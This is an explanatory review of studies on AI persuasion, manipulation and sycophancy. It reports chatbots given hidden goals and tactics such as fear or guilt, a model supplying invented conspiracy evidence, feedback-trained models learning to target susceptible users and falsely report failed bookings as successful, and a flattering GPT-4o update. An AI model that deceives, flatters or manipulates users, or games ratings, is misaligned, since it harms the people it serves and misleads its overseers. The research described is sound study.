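Conspiracy beliefs are a hard test for persuasion, since many psychologists thought evidence hardly affected them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for accepting it, then had a chatbot respond to those reasons. Belief fell by an unusually large amount (d = 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments).

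To find out what had caused this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026) removed one element at a time. Each version had between 127 and 333 participants, whose belief initially averaged about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
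| Participants know that the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI argued without evidence, was clearly weaker. The AI fell back on stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 9/11 attacks, and these had little effect. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The 2025 British study found a larger advantage for conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction.

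The theory that volume persuades may still be consistent with the short-reply version of the conspiracy experiment, which cut the number of claims by a third, from 26 to 18, without measurably weakening the effect. In the contest with the debaters, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. If the cut in claims caused all of that loss, and equal proportional cuts always lose the same number of points, going from 26 to 18 should lose about 1.5 points. That is too small for the conspiracy experiment to detect reliably, since its limit was six or seven points. The experiment does show that a few relevant facts can produce most of the effect.

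An AI can use the same method to promote conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

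This counts as steering, since the researchers chose the direction at random and people's opinions tended to move that way. But it's far from control over a particular person. Everyone started out unsure, and only 7% moved 40 points or more towards a conspiracy theory, compared with 16% who moved that far away from one.

Corrections worked well on average, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced of the conspiracy theory than before they had talked to the AI. But a real deceiver wouldn't do what the researchers did, which was to tell people immediately that the AI had misled them and then have an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories became less persuasive, raising belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by about 11. In 15% of the conversations where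 it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it.

The remaining effect shows that true statements can mislead. A fact-checker would find no error in the statement that the CIA once gave people LSD without telling them and later destroyed most of the files, but it could lead a listener to conclude that the CIA still secretly drugs people.

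### Is this reasoning or exploitation?

After the two large political studies appeared in December 2025, Science Media Centre Spain reported that AI's persuasive power came less from psychological manipulation than from the accumulation of factual claims. The results give this some support, since people changed their views when they heard evidence and hardly changed them when they heard stories, as someone who reasons should. In the 2024 data, people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence changed their views more than others did, although they answered that question about twelve days after the conversation.

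But making many claims could still be manipulative, even without emotional tricks, if it bypassed people's reasoning. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Mercier and his co-authors describe how people check what they hear against what they already know, and this check fails when they know little. AI's lead over human persuaders was indeed larger among volunteers who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. A 294-word reply that arrives at once may also leave little time to think of objections.

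The answer therefore depends partly on which of the three explanations is right. If claims persuade a listener because each one strengthens the case, or because one of them addresses the consideration that matters to him, he is reasoning, though perhaps from false information. If he is only counting claims, the persuader is exploiting a shortcut. An experiment could test this by adding true but irrelevant facts to a good case. The added facts should sway only people who count claims.

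Even a listener who reasons well is, like the player with two buttons, drawing conclusions from evidence that someone else arranged. Argyle makes a similar point about democracy in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. The better argument can be left to win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, and a chatbot told to argue for one side supplies information about one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that these conversations lowered people's belief in false claims but didn't give them a lasting skill at spotting them.

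### Signing, giving and sharing

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether chatbots can get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. The chatbots tried to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

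The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the 8 in the second. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, because they tested few versions and those versions had fairly similar effects on signing. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: opinions changed mostly among people who didn't support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Those supporters may have needed a prompt to sign more than they needed information.

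The last experiment in the contest with human persuaders also measured action. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a typed conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the threefold difference is a rough estimate. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment.

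Changes in people's belief in conspiracy theories did not always bring similar changes in what they would say publicly. In the fourth experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people wrote an imaginary social media post before and after talking to one of four models. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When they argued for it, that share rose by no more than about 9 points with any model, even where belief had risen by 20 points or more. People may be more cautious about supporting a theory publicly than about partly believing it.

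### Months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the volunteers for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell from zero. The people from the charity experiment received another £1, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

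Other studies measured the effect sooner and found that more of it remained. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect on voters remained after slightly more than a month. The fall in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study hardly faded in two months. One possible reason, which no experiment has tested, is that a good answer to someone's evidence for a conspiracy theory remains convincing, while party loyalty, news and friends constantly influence opinions about policy.

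An operator who needed a lasting effect could have a chatbot talk to people repeatedly at almost no cost, but whether the effects would add up is unknown. Volunteers in the 2025 study stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two for the same pay, so some people do find arguing with a machine absorbing. But they had signed up for a paid study, and Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday may not want to spend 15 minutes discussing an issue such as railways.

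## Do manipulative tactics work when a chatbot uses them?

In the experiments on political opinions and conspiracy theories, chatbots persuaded people mostly with factual claims. Few of those experiments used a chatbot instructed to frighten people, make them feel guilty or rush them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a chatbot such instructions in nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

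### The DeepMind experiments

Each participant considered one question from one of three domains. Some assessed a public policy, some divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and some compared two health supplements. They marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then learned more in one of three randomly assigned ways.

- One group read information cards that favoured one option.
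- A second group talked for at least five exchanges with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- A third group talked with the same model, but its instructions also told it to pursue the hidden goal with particular manipulative tactics.

People then marked their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for instance, they could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. The researchers explained afterwards that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

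The table gives some of the results as percentages, calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
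| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect on finance. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it favoured, the share who moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale was 17% with the cards, 42% with the hidden goal, and 49% with both the hidden goal and the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation helped people understand the technical details. If so, the effect would come from explanation as much as from manipulation, and the comparison with cards can't separate the two.

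People's actions changed less than their views. Talking to the model raised the share willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%, but the differences in donations and in spending on supplements could be due to chance.

On health topics, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards and was significantly worse at strengthening a preference people already had. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues think its built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made its conversation dull. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

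Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indians were more likely to sign up for something or spend money, although their existing views strengthened less often. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether the model had more influence in India than elsewhere.

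### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people (its *propensity*) from how much their beliefs or behaviour change (its *efficacy*). Each can matter without the other. A chatbot that tries to make someone feel guilty has treated her badly even if she ignores it. A chatbot may also talk someone into a poor investment without ever using a recognisable trick.

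To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or disparaging another group
- making people doubt others around them, or institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Across all three domains, the instruction made a significant difference in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

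This doesn't prove that the tactics were useless. In the policy conversations, the version with tactics raised the share of people who changed sides by about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the tactics could have added as much as 9 points or taken away 3. In the health conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share by 14 points. The tactics may have caused that increase, but the researchers didn't count them in the health conversations, and people also rated this version as more knowledgeable than the other. The instruction may have worked just by making the chatbot more engaging.

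The individual tactics also had mixed results. In conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their minds or act as it wanted. They were more likely to change their minds when it disparaged another group or made them doubt the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues corrected this analysis after finding an error in their data, and they didn't adjust for having tested many correlations. In difficult cases, the software that identified the tactics agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, and such errors would tend to hide a real link between a tactic and its effect.

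### A hidden goal may be enough

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared assistants that had a hidden goal with one that had none, a comparison the DeepMind experiments lack. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people consulted a neutral assistant that tried to help them. Others consulted an assistant that secretly promoted a harmful option, with or without a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

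| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives the first two financial figures as 35.8% and 62.3%, which would make the gap somewhat smaller.)

The hidden goal made a large difference, but the strategies made almost none. With about 40 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference between the two manipulative assistants. The results were less clear-cut for people's ratings of the options, where the strategies seemed to help in financial decisions but get in the way in emotional ones.

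One reason added tactics might not help is that people notice them. In the financial decisions, nobody who used the neutral assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had a hidden goal and 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the strategies. Even so, most people who used a manipulative assistant called it helpful.

*When LLMs Manipulate*, by Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), seems to support the opposite view, that tactics matter a great deal. In the study, 120 people each completed twelve tasks in which they read AI responses. These responses invoked experts, created urgency, claimed that most people agreed, appealed to the common good or, as a control, were neutral. On a vulnerability index from 0 to 1, authority scored highest (0.58), followed by urgency (0.53), majority opinion (0.49) and altruism (0.46), compared with 0.22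 for the neutral responses.

This study deserves little weight. Its index adds together compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so someone who was annoyed by a pushy message and refused to comply could still score as vulnerable. The paper doesn't report compliance separately or name the model that wrote the responses. Its statistics also conflict. It reports that the type of message accounts for 41% of the relevant variation in the index, but its test result implies about 19%. It also gives the correlation between the strength of the manipulation and the index as both 0.71 and 0.90. At most, the study is a reason to test appeals to authority again with a simpler outcome, such as whether people took the advice.

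The better evidence suggests that fear, guilt and false urgency aren't the main source of a chatbot's influence. In the DeepMind policy experiments, the model given only a hidden goal used none of the eight tactics in more than nine in ten replies, and it still changed many people's minds. Removing every appeal to fear from a chatbot would therefore leave most of this influence in place. The list of tactics omits some that exploit biases less obviously, such as flattery and choosing only the facts that suit one side. Some philosophers also define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition a hidden goal can be manipulative in itself.

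These results describe tactics that researchers chose and described in instructions. A system that learned from people's reactions might find more effective ones.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

An assistant with a hidden goal can influence people only if they take its advice, so their trust may matter more than any particular trick. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an assistant loses that trust. People answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a model from OpenAI. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed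 with each person's original answer.

The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in that fifth conversation. Some had learned the correct answer after each conversation (feedback), and others hadn't.

| Fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person unsure, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Person unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
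| Person sure and correct, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Person sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, since fewer than 100 people took part in those two conditions. Feedback made people more careful, but when they were unsure of their own answer, most still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times.

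Without feedback, people resisted false claims more than true ones in the early conversations, when they felt sure about the questions. But they didn't carry their doubts over to the next question. In one experiment, they rated the adviser that had been right as making fewer mistakes, yet relied on it no more than on the others. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did become warier after catching Claude arguing for a wrong answer, perhaps because they, unlike these participants, were earning money for correct answers.

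Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their last experiment, people who disagreed with the adviser on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was an AI and 50% if it was another participant. But a confirmed record of success also seems to build trust. When an adviser that had always been right disagreed with people who were sure of a correct answer, 67% of those who had feedback abandoned their answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. An operator could exploit this with an assistant that is reliable on questions people can check and misleading on those they can't.

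People were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. Even with feedback, those who had dealt with the adviser that was always wrong thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as deliberately misleading them. This favours a dishonest operator, because users who think an assistant is careless have less reason to ask whose interests it serves.

Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success in these conversations. When an AI adviser flattered the person in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, the reverse of what Asif and colleagues found. The tactics were not randomly assigned, so neither result shows cause and effect. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5, the model in the last experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of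 comparable conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The figures are much higher than those in most persuasion experiments, and they probably overstate what an assistant could do on other subjects. Most of the participants were students answering science puzzles, with nothing to gain by being right. Someone who would give up her answer about a billiard ball might keep her views about abortion. But people often ask an assistant about things they don't know and can't soon check, such as whether a pension plan is any good, and those situations are closer to the conditions without feedback.

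### The cases nobody may test

Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a chatbot could. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used invented products and small bonuses, and treated minor changes in behaviour as a sign of larger risks. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing, and told participants afterwards which options were good.

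These precautions make it hard to generalize from the results. The small stakes may make a chatbot seem more influential than it is, because people have little reason to defend a preference between two supplements they had never heard of. But excluding vulnerable people may hide the worst effects. Someone who is lonely or in a mental health crisis might respond differently to guilt or flattery, especially from a chatbot they have confided in for months. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects they didn't study.

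Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model play the participant, so they could give Gemini more aggressive instructions than they could use with real people. When told to manipulate, Gemini used at least one of the eight tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate in the real conversations. This kind of test can measure how much a model will manipulate, but finding out whether the tactics work requires real people.

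## What happens when AI systems are trained on people's reactions?

A chatbot can learn to flatter people even if the company that trains it never intended that. The company may want to know whether people like its product, so it records clicks, ratings or time spent and trains the system to get more of them. If flattery gets better ratings than candour, training will strengthen the flattery. Researchers first worked out how this happens for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees.

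### Two ways to raise a score

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. Its designers intended the first, but the score rewards both equally.

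A simple model shows where the problem comes from. At step t, the user is in a state zₜ, which includes her mood, beliefs and preferences. The system takes an action aₜ, such as showing her an article. Her reaction gives the system a score r(zₜ, aₜ), and the action also moves her into a new state:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

Training adjusts the system to maximise the expected total score, E[Σ r(zₜ, aₜ)]. This score does not depend on whether the change in her state was good for her.

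Suppose a news app shows a reader one article a day for two days. She has a 60% chance of clicking on local news and a 40% chance of clicking on a crime story. But just seeing a crime headline makes her worry about burglars, which raises her chance of clicking on the next crime story to 90%.

| What the app shows | Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks | Expected clicks by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
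| Local news twice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Better-chosen local news twice | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Crime twice | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

The app can raise its score from 1.20 to 1.30 by learning which local stories she likes, or by frightening her. A developer who sees only the total can't tell which has happened. If worry raised her chance of clicking to 95% instead of 90%, training would push the app towards frightening her.

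An app trained only on each day's clicks would show her local news on the first day, because 0.60 is more than 0.40. The app has an incentive to frighten her only if its training also counts the second day's clicks. A company might create this incentive without noticing if it starts counting later clicks for a good reason, such as wanting its readers to be satisfied for longer.

### When short-sighted training fails

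Krueger and colleagues found that a seemingly sensible precaution, training a system only on immediate reactions, can fail. In their test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it never did.

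The researchers then added a second layer of training. They ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed. One likely reason is that copies that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds, so the selection kept them.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any action that increases later reward by changing the situation, including by changing a user. A company selects in a similar way when it tries several versions of an app for a month and keeps the one people use most. Even if the company trained each version only on immediate clicks, choosing this way favours versions that bring people back.

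Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. With the extra layer of selection, the site's recommender became more accurate sooner, but it also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader. Because the researchers built the simulation so that articles could change readers, it can't show how much real news sites do this. It does show that changing the training method can increase the effect even when the goal stays the same.

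The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the cooperation game but not on the news site.

### Telling a good change from a bad one

People's tastes change all the time, often for the better, so a company can't treat every change as damage. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to look for suspicious changes before releasing a new recommender. The company first trains a model of how people's preferences develop, using records of what they saw and chose. It then simulates how those people would respond to the new recommender. Finally, it estimates how much they would have valued the recommended items if their preferences had developed in a way that seems safe.

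The paper uses two such standards. One is people's initial preferences, as in the last column of the news example. The other is the preferences they would have developed if they had seen a random selection of items, which roughly stands in for having no recommender. The table gives results for three recommenders with simulated users.

| How the same choices score | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
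|---|---|---|---|
| By users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their original preferences | 1.99 | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after random items | 2.01 | -1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained on long-term engagement alone scored highest on engagement, but its users got nothing of value from what they chose, judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender also changed people's preferences, though less. Carroll and colleagues trained the third recommender on the engagement score and the two safe standards, all weighted equally. It kept people much closer to both standards. Its engagement was about 30% lower than with the recommender trained on long-term engagement alone, but only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted one.

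These standards are rough. A music service that introduced a teenager to jazz would score badly by her original preferences, even if she were delighted. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. They also chose a simulation in which shifting users towards certain preferences would increase engagement, because users with those preferences behaved more predictably. They say that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The later experiments on X found that its algorithm had changed whom people followed, but did not show that training had favoured the algorithm for this reason.

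### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot can do more than choose a user's next article, because it writes its own messages and can fit them to what she has said. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what training on ratings could do to a language model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

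Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- Users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and who rewarded support for the idea, got encouragement and sometimes practical tips.
- Users who asked political questions got strong agreement, however extreme their views.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, heard less about the risks, and more of them went ahead.
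- Users who asked for a flight or another booking heard that it had gone through when the booking tool had in fact failed. They couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it.

The third setting is closest to the news example, because the model first changed what the user did and then received a better rating for it. This depended on the assumption, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, that the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the drug and theft conversations, the model didn't have to change the users, only learn that agreeing with them was rewarded.

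In the first setting, all the simulated users rewarded bad advice. In a further experiment, only 2% did, and the background information about them suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. According to the paper, this also happened when the background information didn't describe those users as gullible.

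A hypothetical example shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. Giving everyone good advice produces 692 thumbs-up, and encouraging everyone produces 116. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest good advice produces 704. Training therefore favours telling the two groups apart, but the total rises by less than 2%, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

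Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. General tests don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding conversations from safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of it, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.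 The filter targeted obvious harm, and this tactic was harder to recognise.

Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when that meant misreading her situation. They warn against treating this as evidence of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Intent isn't needed to explain the advice, because training kept the replies that scored well, much as the selection between programs kept those that cooperated.

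### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Less than six months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update with a related fault to real users. It was a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

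OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company rates a model's replies on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

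It is clearer why the checks failed. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions and released it. A trial that measures whether people like a model repeats the mistake in the training, because if people like being flattered, it can't show that the model flatters them too much.

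OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat such faults as a reason to delay a release, even when users' ratings are good.

### What flattery does to judgement

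Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how much AI systems flatter people and how the flattery affects them. Across 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, the AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

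Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a model that took their side, about as readily as commercial systems do, and the other half talked to one that didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who used the flattering model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

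In two further experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply, either flattering or critical. The effects were larger, with gaps between the two groups of 1.5 to 2 points in how right people felt and 1.0 to 1.5 points in their willingness to repair things. People are probably easier to sway about an imaginary quarrel than a real one. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

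None of these experiments included a neutral reply, so the gaps could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody could check who had been in the wrong, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The experiment shows that the AI's attitude affected how people judged their own behaviour, and it is worrying for a company's training method to determine that attitude by accident.

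Telling people that advice came from an AI didn't protect them from its flattery. In one experiment, researchers told some people that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected their judgement about as much. Flattery may work partly because people mistake it for an independent opinion. It had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective, and many people described the flattering models as fair or honest.

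People also preferred the flattering models, rating their replies 9% to 15% better. In the experiment with real conflicts, they were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users would reward bad advice, and these results make a mild version of that assumption more credible. A company that trained on such ratings would teach its model to take the user's side. But people only said they intended to return, and their ratings after one conversation can't show whether they would still value the model after a year of unresolved quarrels.

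Flattery is also a limited tool for steering people, because it strengthens the opinions they already have rather than moving them to new ones. Hacking in the strong sense would require the operator to choose the outcome, but when a model agrees with everyone, the outcome depends on what each user already thinks. Flattery may still make people more receptive later, since it increased their trust in the model by 6% to 9% in the same experiments.

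### Sales, votes and goodbyes

Other scores can reward other kinds of bad behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users.

| What the model was competing for | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
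| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is relative. If one post in 100 had contained disinformation before training, about three in 100 would contain it afterward. The results don't show that the deception caused the gains. In the large British study of political persuasion, models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive, but telling one to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. Some of the dishonesty that El and Zou found may be a by-product of training models to make a stronger case.

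If an AI system is scored on how long people use it, that goal conflicts most openly with what the user wants when she says goodbye. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by using a hook to keep her talking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) lists guilt, appeals for sympathy and the fear of missing out among the emotional tactics that researchers have found in AI systems.

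An app may make someone feel guilty for leaving because it was trained on data about time spent, because a developer wrote the behaviour into its instructions, or because the model is imitating clingy lovers in the text it learned from. Whatever the cause, a company that measures time spent will see the behaviour as a success. In the DeepMind experiments, people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that appealed to guilt. But guilt may work better at keeping someone in an app, because getting her to send one more message is easier than changing her view of a policy.

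### Do users and companies correct the problem?

According to Antena 3, Harari told The Economist that neither evolution nor the market can be relied on to produce AI that seeks the truth, because organisms also learn to survive by lying and manipulating. The opposite view is that people stop using products they regret, so a company that makes its customers miserable to improve this month's figures will lose them.

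How well training on people's reactions works depends on whether people find out they were misled. A traveller whose chatbot lied about her flight will find out at the airport at the latest, and she may never use the chatbot again. Someone whose chatbot assured him that his brother was to blame for their quarrel may never learn that an apology would have ended it, and he may well recommend the chatbot to others.

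A company's figures can improve even when people leave. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Sixty enjoy its flattery and rate it 5 out of 5, and forty dislike it and rate it 2, so the average is 3.8. If half of those who dislike it leave, the average rises to 4.25. Something similar happened on the news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated. Readers who didn't like what it showed them used it less, which left the recommender with a more predictable audience. A company that also counts its users would notice that twenty had left, but it would have to ask them to find out why.

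OpenAI's response shows that a company can notice the effect and reverse it quickly. But this case was unusually easy to notice, because the change was sudden and many people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If a model became slightly more flattering with each update, no single version would stand out. Behaviour aimed at a small group would be even harder to notice from average ratings or public complaints.

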